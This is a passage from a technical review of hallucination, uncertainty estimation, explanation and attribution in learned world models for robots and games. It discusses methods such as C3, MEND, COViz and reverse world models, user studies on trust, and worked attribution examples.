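Hansen and Wang argue that all three types of hallucination come from gaps in the training data, calling hallucination "inherently a data coverage issue". As their best evidence, they collected 50 episodes for each unseen task and trained the model further on these along with episodes from ten familiar tasks. Average reconstruction quality on the unseen tasks rose from 17.4 dB to at least 34.7 dB, even when the robot or game character had received no commands.

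| Source of the 50 episodes | ΔPSNR on unseen tasks (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −12.4 | not given |
| No commands | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen for a high round-trip residual | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |

The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118. A version of the original model with rebalanced training scored 0.276 before it had any data from these tasks. The episodes without commands therefore made the plans worse, even though they made the pictures far better.

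When Hansen and Wang updated only the dynamics model, not the encoder or decoder, rollouts on the unseen tasks remained more than 11 dB worse than a repeated frame. Most of the initial failure on new tasks therefore came from the encoder and decoder.

The rebalanced training sampled every task equally rather than every frame, because long Atari episodes otherwise dominate. On held-out recordings of the 200 training tasks, this raised ΔPSNR by 0.88 dB and the action-shuffle ratio by 0.29. However, none of the reported variants gave both parts of the model the same extra training with ordinary sampling, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

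Other results fit the claim less well. The number of frames in a task hardly predicts failure. Frame count is a crude measure of coverage, though, because thousands of frames of a swinging pendulum contain few distinct situations. Distance to the nearest neighbours measures more directly how unusual a situation is, but for divergent scenes it is a much worse predictor than scene motion.

An encoder and decoder from the video model Wan 2.1 reconstructed the unseen tasks at 36.6 dB without further training. Wan 2.1's training set was several orders of magnitude larger, so broad visual data can apparently substitute for data from the task itself. Hansen and Wang's experiments show that suitable data reduces hallucination. They did not vary the size or design of their own dynamics model, so a larger or different model might also hallucinate less on the same data.

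### Whether disagreement between seeds measures ignorance

Hansen and Wang describe inter-seed variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but random draws from one model also vary because the environment is random. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, separate the two with the law of total covariance. They apply it to a single noise-removal step, but the same identity holds for a finished prediction $z$ given the past frames and action $c$:

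$$
\mathrm{Cov}(z \mid c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Cov}(z \mid c, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid c, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}
$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The training data leaves many settings of the weights plausible, and the subscript $\theta$ means that the average or covariance is taken over these settings. The aleatoric term is the spread of a single model's predictions, averaged over the plausible models. The epistemic term is how much the plausible models' average predictions differ.

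Inter-seed variance comes from a single set of trained weights, so it estimates the spread inside the aleatoric term and leaves out the epistemic term. It can be high for a perfect model of the rough table and low for a wrong forecast about the steel block.

The signal may still track ignorance indirectly, because a network can learn too wide a spread where it had little data. In Hansen and Wang's experiments, corrected inter-seed variance fell by 0.14 with the rebalanced training, which suggests that more balanced data can remove part of it. A simulator with adjustable randomness would allow a clearer test of whether the signal follows the randomness or the amount of training data.

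Holding the noise fixed and varying the model measures ignorance more directly. *EMoE* (2025) does this for image generators by feeding the same starting noise through different expert components and measuring how much their internal states differ. An ensemble of separately trained models permits the same comparison. FLARE, a method from Gupta and colleagues, avoids training several models. It holds the random draws fixed and estimates how much the output would change if the weights changed by amounts that the training data still allows. To limit computation, it uses a random sample of weights from all layers.

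One test of FLARE used a toy dataset of nine clusters of points, where the generator sometimes produced points in the empty gaps between clusters. FLARE gave these invented points high uncertainty, while BayesDiff, an earlier method that mixes both kinds of uncertainty, gave them low uncertainty. The other experiments used synthetic time series, so FLARE's value for world models is still untested.

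### C3 and confidence heatmaps

An operator can't tell from a single number per forecast whether the problem is at the gripper or in the background. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with C3, a method that attaches a confidence value to each part of a predicted frame. C3 adds a probe, a small transformer that takes the video model's internal features as input. For each number in the predicted latent frame, the probe outputs the probability that that number's error is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. The training label $y$ is 1 if the error is below $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Training the probe doesn't change the video model's weights.

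The probe learns from a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. An example is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability. Suppose that 70% of predictions of a certain kind are accurate. The expected penalty is

$$
0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2,
$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The absolute difference $|q-y|$ looks just as reasonable, but its expected value is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. A probe trained on it would learn to state certainty about predictions that are wrong 30% of the time.

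Mei and colleagues built three versions. The first uses a fixed error threshold, the second accepts any threshold when used, and the third, a multi-class version, assigns probabilities to a series of error ranges. They display the confidence values by encoding plain red, green and blue frames into the latent space, blending these according to the values, and decoding the result into a coloured video.

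In their examples, red areas cover a carrot that appears from nowhere and a green object that suddenly appears in the gripper. Red also covers areas hidden behind the robot's arm, where the model has no way to know what is there, so a red patch isn't necessarily an invention. Blue marks the low end of the error range, red the middle and green the high end. A patch that the probe confidently rates as wrong should be green, so someone looking only for red would miss it.

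Mei and colleagues checked calibration by sorting predictions into 20 bins according to confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. On 83 test recordings from DROID, a varied collection of robot-arm data, the expected error was 0.073 and the maximum was 0.174.

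They also recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot under conditions unlike the training data, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects and an altered gripper. The expected error was 0.100 and the maximum 0.171, so calibration held up fairly well even though the videos got worse. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover these conditions, and 50 trajectories from one robot setup are a small sample. Mei and colleagues describe this as detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they report only calibration figures and example heatmaps, not rates of detection or false alarms.

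The confidence values are much worse at ranking errors. Confidence should fall as error rises, so the two should be negatively correlated. On Bridge, another set of robot-arm recordings, the correlation was −0.373 for the fixed-threshold version and −0.172 for the adjustable one. On DROID it was −0.149. These are weak relationships. For the multi-class version the correlation was positive, so higher confidence went with larger errors. Mei and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training examples with large errors. When they capped the error range at 0.2, the correlation became −0.130, but this is weak support for their explanation because they chose the cap after seeing the first result.

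A probe can be well calibrated even if its confidence correlates only weakly with accuracy. If 90% of patches are accurate, a probe that assigns 90% confidence to every patch is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the invented carrot from the table. Robot videos are prone to this problem because most of each frame hardly changes.

A simpler method ranked errors slightly better than C3. Mei and colleagues generated several videos from the same input and used the variance between them as the uncertainty. This variance had a correlation of 0.42 with error, compared with −0.36 for C3 in the same test. The signs differ because the variance measures uncertainty and C3 measures confidence. They call the simpler method an approximate ensemble, but it uses a single model with different seeds, much like Hansen and Wang's inter-seed variance. C3's advantage is that it needs only one generated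 video.

### Detecting errors without labelled examples

C3's probe needs to know during training which predictions were wrong. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, remove this requirement by learning only from real transitions. They take a real next latent state, add random noise to it, and train a network to point back towards the original, given the current state. At the time of use, the network receives the world model's prediction instead. The warning value is

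$$
\mathcal{D} = \lVert s_\theta(\hat z_{t+1} \mid z_t) \rVert^2,
$$

where $s_\theta$ is the network's output, an arrow from the predicted state towards states that normally follow $z_t$. A long arrow means that the prediction is far from any of them. The latent state has 196 parts, each tied to a patch of the image, so the length of the arrow in each part also shows where the error is.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on a frozen world model in two simple navigation environments, Wall and a maze. It detected wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 in Wall and 0.69 in the maze. For locating the wrong patches, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.71 in Wall and 0.87 in the maze, compared with 0.50 for chance. Localisation also worked deep into a rollout, when the worst fifth of the patches accounted for more than 80% of the total error.

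The network doesn't take the action as input, so it can detect only states that no action could produce. If the arm pushes right and the model predicts that the block moves left, the predicted state is still possible, so MEND can't detect the error. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a second network that infers the action from the two states and compares it with the real action. Its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance, because the world model was given the true action and even its wrong predictions generally remained consistent with it. Hansen and Wang's action-shuffle test is better suited to this problem, but it needs recordings of real outcomes.

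MEND still relies partly on known outcomes, because Alrasheed and colleagues rescale $\mathcal{D}$ using predictions they already know to be correct. This doesn't affect the AUROC, because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but an operator would need such predictions to choose an alarm level. For the evaluation, the researchers labelled the half of predictions with the larger errors as wrong, so the results don't show how often MEND would give false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Both environments are also deterministic. On a rough table, this labelling would count a possible resting place for the block as an error whenever the real block stopped elsewhere.

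### Comparing a detector with human judgement

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, built a detector to reduce the reward a robot policy receives for success in unreliable imagined futures. It takes eight predicted frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout, and outputs one hallucination score. They created the training targets automatically from four measures of a clip's quality, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

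$$
h^* = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\,(q_{\text{features}} + q_{\text{depth}} + q_{\text{motion}} + q_{\text{image}})
$$

The first three terms compare the image features, distances from the camera, and movement in the predicted clip with those in the real one. The image term comes from MUSIQ, a program that rates how good a picture looks without comparing it to anything.

People then labelled 50 clips from 50 simulated robot trajectories and judged that 18 contained hallucinations. The detector's AUROC against these labels was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.99). The feature, depth and motion measures each scored between 0.89 and 0.91, but unlike the detector, they require the real future frames. With so few clips, the differences between these four scores may be due to chance.

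MUSIQ's AUROC was 0.31, with a confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.48, entirely below chance. Clips with hallucinations therefore tended to look better than clips without them. Chen and colleagues advise against using image quality to judge hallucinations, yet it makes up a quarter of their training target. Removing image quality from the target would be easy to test and might improve the detector.

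Standard measures for whole sets of generated videos have a similar weakness. Khose, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the WFM-Eval evaluation framework, report that the widely used quality measures FVD and FID miss the failures that determine whether a robot can learn from generated video. They also tested vision-language models as judges of whether the robot in a video completes its task. No single judge was reliable, and combining several did not help because their opposing biases did not cancel out.

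## Showing imagined futures to people

Suppose a robot arm pushes a block from the left when an observer expected a push from the right. A developer can show the observer the future that the world model predicts after the push from the left, so they can check where the robot is heading. The developer can also show the predicted future after a push from the right, so the observer can compare the two outcomes. A third option is to show an earlier scene in which the policy would have pushed from the right, which suggests what to change on the table.

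### The future under the chosen action

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology) describes a prototype that continues a DreamerV3 agent's recorded behaviour in imagination. The rollout starts from one or more recorded steps, and the policy picks the actions. At each step, the software estimates the reward and whether the agent has reached its goal. The rollout can continue until the model predicts success, or indefinitely. If the agent is supposed to move a block onto a mark, a developer who sees the imagined block stop beside it learns that the agent may be pursuing the wrong goal.

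Wenninghoff describes the imagined future as the agent's plan, which is misleading because DreamerV3's policy doesn't use rollouts when it acts. The pictures were also blurry, at 64 by 64 pixels, and the imagined world did not stay the same, so an agent that walked in a circle could come back to a different place. This makes the pictures poor evidence about a route through a maze.

Wenninghoff and Schwammberger (2025), in *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation*, compare imagined steps with observed ones to find out which part of the system caused a failure. For example, if a block is supposed to land on a mark and does so only in the imagined steps, the world model is at fault. If the block misses the mark in both and the model still predicted a high reward, the reward predictor is at fault. The comparison can also reveal errors in the estimate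 of later rewards. Because it requires the real outcome, it can only explain a failure after it happens.

Describing imagined futures in words avoids blurry pictures. Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, trained a translator called Somniloquy that turns a sequence of DreamerV3's latent states into text. During training, a rule-based narrator with access to the simulator's true state describes each recorded sequence, and the translator learns to reproduce the description. In deterministic environments, translations of imagined sequences accurately described what the agent went on to do. The translator learns only from the narrator's descriptions, so if they never mention cracks, its translations won't mention that a block is about to crack. Wrong translations can also be as fluent as correct ones, so readers don't get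 the visible sign of doubt that blur gives in a picture.

*Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020) summarises many rollouts as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, instead of showing a single rollout. The agent collects fuel on an 8-by-8 grid and heads for a goal while an adversary chases it. A tree built from imagined episodes predicted the outcome of real ones with 85.9% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for a tree built from real episodes. These figures overstate how well both trees predict, because most episodes ended the same way. When successes and failures count equally, accuracy falls to 63.1% and 65.9% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

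### Intended outcomes recorded during training

All of these explanations use the finished model. DreamerV3's world model keeps changing during training, so the imagined futures that shaped the policy may differ from the ones the finished model predicts. If an early version wrongly predicted that pushes from the right would tip the block over, the policy may still avoid those pushes after the model has corrected the error. A new rollout would show the block sliding safely, which wouldn't explain why the policy avoids pushing from the right.

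Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, therefore record expected outcomes while the agent learns. They start from Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each estimating the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. Alongside each value they keep a belief map $H(s,a)$, which counts how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action afterwards. After each step of experience, both change by the same rule:

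$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\,\big]\\
H(s,a) &\leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $a^*$ the action with the highest value there. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each correction, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the current state and action. If both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action, then at every point in training

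$$
Q(s,a) = \sum_i H_i(s,a)\, R_i,
$$

where $i$ runs over all pairs of states and actions and $R_i$ is the reward for pair $i$. The belief map therefore accounts for the whole value. If the agent values a push at 2, the map shows which expected events add up to 2.

Yau and colleagues also argue that the future an agent expects can't be recovered after training. In their example, two routes lead to a reward of 2, so the starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent learned from. A single value therefore doesn't identify the expected future. Someone with the full table of values and the environment's rules could follow the highest-valued actions forward, but this would show what the agent would do now, not which experiences produced the values.

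In the card game blackjack, an agent's belief map differed from a forward simulation. The agent had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience and stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed why, since it overstated how often drawing would take the hand over 21. A forward simulation deals from the true deck, so it can't show this mistake. In CartPole, the two differed because the agent saw only rough ranges of position and speed. Its belief map therefore covered many futures, while repeated simulations from the same start gave identical runs.

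With neural networks, the belief map no longer matches the value exactly, because the networks start from random weights instead of zeros. Yau and colleagues also found the method best suited to small problems that are easy to display. A rough equivalent for DreamerV3 would be to save a sample of the rollouts that trained the policy.

### The future under an action not taken

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) show people the outcome of an action that the agent rejected. They tested their method, COViz, on agents that drive a car on a simulated motorway. At each step, the software makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its policy for seven steps. It then restores the original situation and continues with the preferred action. The viewer sees both futures in one video, with a red rectangle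 marking where the car would have gone.

To decide which moments are worth showing, Amitai and colleagues compare the agent's own estimates of how good the two final states are:

$$
\mathrm{Im}(s) = \big|\,V(s^{\text{chosen}}_{+k}) - V(s^{\text{rejected}}_{+k})\,\big|
$$

$V$ is the reward the agent expects from a state onwards, and $k$ is the number of steps. They also tried choosing moments by how much the values of the actions differed. At those moments the agent usually returned to its original path at once, so the two futures looked almost identical. A robot arm that is made to nudge the block once from the right might likewise go straight back to the left.

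COViz needs no learned world model because it can rewind the simulator. A robot developer can't rewind events on a real table, so they would have to use a world model to predict the alternative future. The model's training data probably contains few examples of actions that the policy avoids, so its forecasts may be least accurate for the alternatives that people ask about.

Amitai and colleagues ran two studies comparing COViz with reward decomposition, a bar chart that splits an action's expected reward into its sources. Participants watched several driving agents and judged which of two rewards each agent valued more, such as driving fast or changing lanes. In the first study, each of the 115 participants saw one type of explanation. The 49 participants in the second study saw all three types.

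| What participants saw | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars together | 64% | 63% |

Amitai and colleagues describe 42% and 45% as better than guessing, which implies that participants had more than two answers to choose from. The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. A video shows what happens, and the bars add information about why the agent prefers it.

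In the second study, most participants preferred one of the less informative displays. COViz alone was ranked first by 57%, and 53% ranked the combination last. Ratings of satisfaction and confidence didn't differ significantly between formats.

### The scene in which the policy would have acted differently

Singh and colleagues use a reverse world model to generate an earlier scene. A person first names the action they expected, such as a push from the right. The ordinary world model predicts the scene after that push. The reverse model then uses the push and the predicted scene to generate a latent state for the moment before the push. The person compares the picture decoded from this state with the real scene. If the block in the picture is further from the table's edge than the real block, the person might try moving the real one.

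Training the reverse model requires no new data. Singh and colleagues take the recorded sequences from which DreamerV3 learns, remove the rewards and end-of-episode markers, and reverse the order of the rest. They shift the actions by one step so that each image is paired with the action that led to it. They then train a second network on these sequences to predict the previous image from later ones. It has 25 million parameters, the same as the forward model, and nearly the same training objective.

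Singh and colleagues present the result as a scene in which the policy would have chosen the action, but this doesn't follow from the training. A reverse model learns which scenes preceded an action and its result in the recordings. By Bayes' rule, the probability it should give to an earlier scene $s_t$ is

$$
p(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\beta(a_t \mid s_t)\;d(s_t),
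$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $s_{t+1}$ is its result and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the chance that the action turns the earlier scene into this result. The last, $d(s_t)$, is how often the scene occurs in the recordings. Only $\beta(a_t \mid s_t)$, how often the agent took the action in that scene, carries information about the policy. Even this mixes the choices of many earlier versions of the policy, so the finished one may choose differently.

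The reverse model could return the scene in front of the robot as the earlier scene, because the forward model started from it to predict the result of a push from the right. But the policy has just pushed from the left in that scene. The reverse model avoids returning it only if the scene, or a push from the right in it, is rare in the recordings.

A direct check is to give the generated scene to the policy and see which action it picks. Singh and colleagues don't report this check. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) ran it on a generator that changes video game screens as little as possible to make an agent choose a different action. The agents picked the intended action for 46% to 70% of the altered screens, compared with 17% to 28% for an older method. Neither method uses a reverse world model, so the rates don't apply to generators that do, but they show that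 plausible pictures can often fail the check.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) builds the check into the search. It tries sequences of actions from the present state and keeps only the resulting states in which the policy picks the requested action. It favours states that take few steps to reach, along a path the agent would probably take itself. It repeats each sequence several times because chance events might change the policy's choice. This requires an environment in which the software can try thousands of actions. The search would also miss a scene that only a person could arrange, for instance by lifting the block and turning it over, which is the kind of change Singh and colleagues want people to discover.

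### The randomised study of reverse world models

Singh and colleagues tested their pictures on 70 people, who didn't need any knowledge of AI to take part. Participants watched an agent try to make coffee in a modified version of the game Crafter, where the recipes used odd ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the world and the agent failed. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

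All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the agent's behaviour. One snapshot showed the moment the agent left the best path, and the other three showed random moments. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, for each snapshot, a generated picture of the scene in which the agent would supposedly have acted correctly. The other 33 did not.

| Change to the world | Correct with explanation | Correct without | p-value |
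|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% | 0.006 |
| Needed object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% | 0.00001 |
| Needed object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% | 0.003 |
| Needed object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% | 0.0003 |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% | below 0.00001 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. The combined p-value treats all 280 answers as independent although each person gave four, so it overstates the certainty. The p-values for individual scenarios don't have this problem, and the effect is large in each scenario. When the missing object wasn't needed for the recipe, most people failed even with the pictures. Participants took about as long with the pictures (3.55 minutes per scenario) as without them (3.68 minutes).

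In surveys afterwards, the explanation group reported higher satisfaction (p ≈ 0.004), higher trust (p ≈ 0.03) and lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001). Only the trust result would lose significance under a standard correction for multiple tests, which for three surveys lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

The agents made the task unusually easy to explain. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted them to a fixed layout on a 15-by-15 grid, and never moved, blocked or removed an object during training. The reverse model could therefore generate little except the usual layout, regardless of the policy. Participants could have found the change by comparing the two pictures. A snapshot of the unchanged world might have helped them just as much, and giving such snapshots to a third group would have tested this.

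The researchers also knew the correct action and used it to generate the pictures. Someone with a real robot would have to work out which action the robot should have taken, and when. Singh and colleagues hope that people will use the pictures to change an agent's behaviour by rearranging its surroundings, but they didn't ask participants to try this.

### Trust in wrong pictures

Participants who saw the explanations reported more trust in an agent that had just failed in all four scenarios. This may be reasonable if they trusted it only to fail in ways they could understand. The study had no group that saw misleading pictures, so it can't show whether those would have raised trust just as much.

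*MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, includes a video in which the model Wan2.2 shows a robot cleanly lifting a milk carton, although the instruction given to the model specified a failure. The real robot failed to lift the carton. Wan2.2 probably made this error because it was trained mostly on successful attempts. In a Crafter example from *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), lava appears in the real game from the second step but never in the imagined future, so a person who saw only the imagined future would have no reason to stop the agent.

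Over-reliance means accepting a wrong forecast or recommendation. To measure it, researchers have to show people both right and wrong forecasts and record which ones they accept. Suppose that operators without pictures accept 80% of right forecasts and 30% of wrong ones, and that pictures raise these figures to 95% and 60%. Operators would report more trust in a survey, but if half of the forecasts are wrong, their share of correct decisions would fall from 75% to 67.5%.

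Huber and colleagues expected the older method's generated pictures to mislead people, since at most 28% of them changed a Pacman agent's action as intended. Participants had to identify the object that mattered most to each of three agents. They averaged 0.80 correct answers without generated pictures, 1.18 with the older method's pictures and 1.65 with the new method's. The older method's pictures don't seem to have misled participants here, perhaps because they still showed which objects the agent responded to.

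This better understanding didn't lead to better decisions about which agent to trust. When participants chose an agent to score points or survive for as long as possible, the three groups' results did not differ significantly. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowing which strategy works in Pacman. Similarly, an operator may understand that a robot avoids the table's edge without knowing whether that is wise for a heavy block.

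Studies of other kinds of AI explanation disagree about whether bad explanations raise trust. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) found that accurate but irrelevant data in an explanation could increase trust in a plainly unfair model. An imagined future contains plenty of accurate but irrelevant detail, because the table and background are usually right even when the block is wrong. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible explanations that didn't reflect its reasoning. The first result seems more relevant to world models, because people may have fewer opinions of their own about how a block will slide than about songs.

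Showing people a reason to doubt the AI can help if the timing is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% by showing counter-explanations only when a user's trust was high. The benefit was smaller when every decision came with one, possibly because people stopped reading them closely. For a robot, the equivalent would be to show the operator a rollout in which the push fails when they are about to approve the push without hesitation. This requires a world model that can generate the failure, which Wan2.2 did not do for the milk carton even when the instruction called for it.

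## Attributing a forecast to observations and actions

A rollout can show a block falling to the floor without showing which inputs led the model to predict the fall. Attribution scores are meant to identify those inputs, but they depend on the number being explained, the inputs being scored, the formula, and the baseline the method compares with the real input.

### Choosing the number and the inputs

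A world model outputs many numbers at every step, but most attribution methods explain one number at a time. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) therefore pick a single output of a forecasting model, or a summary such as the average over an area. For the robot arm, the number could be the block's position at step 20 or the predicted reward. A JEPA outputs neither, but a probe can read the block's position from the latent state, in which case the attribution scores describe the model and the probe together.

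Summarizing a forecast as one number can hide effects. For example, a push that moves one block left and another equally far right gets a score of zero for their average position. Scoring each block separately and adding the absolute values of the scores avoids this, but the total no longer shows direction. If the model samples its predictions, every evaluation should use the same random draws. Otherwise, differences between draws also affect the scores.

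The inputs can be pixels, objects, earlier frames or actions. A single pixel rarely changes a forecast, so scores for patches or whole objects are easier to read, although someone has to mark the objects. Scores for earlier frames can show whether the model takes the block's speed from them. Scores for actions are often the most useful to an operator, who can change the push but not features of the scene such as shadows.

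### Five formulas

Let $f$ be the number to explain, $x$ the real input with $n$ parts, and $x'$ the baseline. For a set $S$ of parts, $x_S$ takes the parts in $S$ from the real input and the rest from the baseline. $N$ is the set of all parts. The score of part $i$ is then one of the following:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Gradient:}\quad & \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\\
\text{Input times gradient:}\quad & x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\\
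\text{Integrated gradients:}\quad & (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\\
\text{Shapley value:}\quad & \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\big]\\
\text{Occlusion:}\quad & f(x)-f(x_{N\setminus\{i\}})
\end{aligned}
$$

The gradient measures sensitivity, the change in $f$ per unit of a very small change in one input. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a rough estimate of how much that input contributes to $f$, compared with an input of zero.

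A gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. A block's position follows such a function if the block slides with the push until it hits a wall at 1. After a push of 2, the block is at the wall and a slightly harder push would not move it further, so the gradient is 0 even though the push moved the block there.

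The integrated gradients method of Sundararajan and colleagues avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input. In the wall example, it gives the push a score of 1. Its scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, approximating the average takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

Shapley values come from game theory. The method starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, and records how much $f$ changes at each switch. An input's score is the average change in $f$ from switching it, taken over all possible orders. These scores also add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, but an exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of inputs. With 20 actions, that means about a million rollouts, so researchers usually sample some of the orders. Occlusion needs only one extra rollout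 per input, in which the baseline value replaces the real one.

### A gripper and two pushes

Suppose the world model has learned that a block moves by $g \times a$ metres at each step. The push is $a$, and $g$ is 1 when the gripper is closed around the block and 0 when it is open. The block starts at 0, the gripper is closed, and the arm makes two pushes of 0.2, so the predicted final position is

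$$
f = g\,(a_1+a_2) = 1 \times (0.2+0.2) = 0.4.
$$

| Method and baseline | Gripper | Push 1 | Push 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | no meaning |
| Input times gradient | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion; open gripper, no pushes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients; open gripper, no pushes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values; open gripper, no pushes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
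| Integrated gradients; closed gripper, no pushes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients; open gripper, same pushes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The gradients predict the effect of small adjustments. One more centimetre of push moves the block one centimetre further, and loosening the grip from 1 to 0.9 moves it four centimetres less. The gradients don't show that the pushes matter more than the gripper, because the inputs have different units. If the pushes were measured in centimetres and the position still in metres, each push's gradient would be 0.01, though the forecast would be the same.

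The input-times-gradient attributions add up to 0.8, twice the distance the block moved. The block moves only if the gripper is closed and the arm pushes, and the method assigns the full movement to the gripper and again to the pushes. Occlusion does the same, since either opening the gripper or removing both pushes eliminates all the movement.

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients compares the forecast with the one for an open gripper and a still arm. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, the gripper value rises from 0 to 1 and each push from 0 to 0.2. The gradient for the gripper rises from 0 to 0.4, averaging 0.2, and the gradient for each push rises from 0 to 1, averaging 0.5. Multiplying each average gradient by the change in its input gives 0.2 for the gripper and 0.1 for each push. The gripper therefore gets half the credit, and the pushes share the rest.

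With the closed-gripper baseline, the gripper scores 0 because it is closed in both situations, even though the grip matters. These scores suit an operator who has already decided to hold the block and wants to know what each push adds. An operator deciding whether to let go while the arm keeps moving needs the baseline with an open gripper and the same pushes, which attributes the full 0.4 to the gripper.

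Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here, but not always. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

### Baselines for images and actions

A black image is a common baseline for programs that recognise objects, because it usually contains no evidence for any object. For a world model, it represents a scene in which nothing is visible, and the model may predict something arbitrary from it. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025), which uses integrated gradients to find out which variables in a robot's environment influence others, instead uses a baseline for which the model outputs roughly zero. This makes sense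 if the output is a movement, since zero then means that nothing moves, but zero has no such special meaning if the output is a position.

Input times gradient always uses a baseline of zero, so what the baseline represents depends on how engineers scaled the data. Higgs and colleagues point out that zero in raw units may be a state the system never visits, whereas zero in standardised data is the average state. For actions, the meaning of zero also depends on the type of command. A velocity command of zero keeps an arm still, but if the commands are target joint angles, zeros move the arm to a particular pose.

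Another recorded frame, such as the same table without the block, is often a better baseline. Even then, images along the straight line between the two frames show a half-transparent block, which the model never saw in training. Occlusion can also create unfamiliar images. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) replaced camera images with the average image in its main analysis and tried plain grey, blur and noise as alternatives. If the ranking of the inputs changes with the replacement, the ranking partly reflects the model's response to unfamiliar images.

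Attribution methods measure different things, so their scores are not interchangeable. Higgs and colleagues compared methods on a network that forecasts the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of convection. Signed gradient scores were almost uncorrelated with signed scores from input times gradient and related methods (correlations of −0.08 to 0.02).

### Gradients through a long rollout

Let $s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t)$ be the world model's update of the latent state, and let $f=c(s_H)$ be the block's position after $H$ steps. A small change to action $a_k$ changes the next state, which changes the one after it, and so on to the end. The chain rule multiplies these effects:

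$$
\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}
= \frac{\partial c}{\partial s_H}\;
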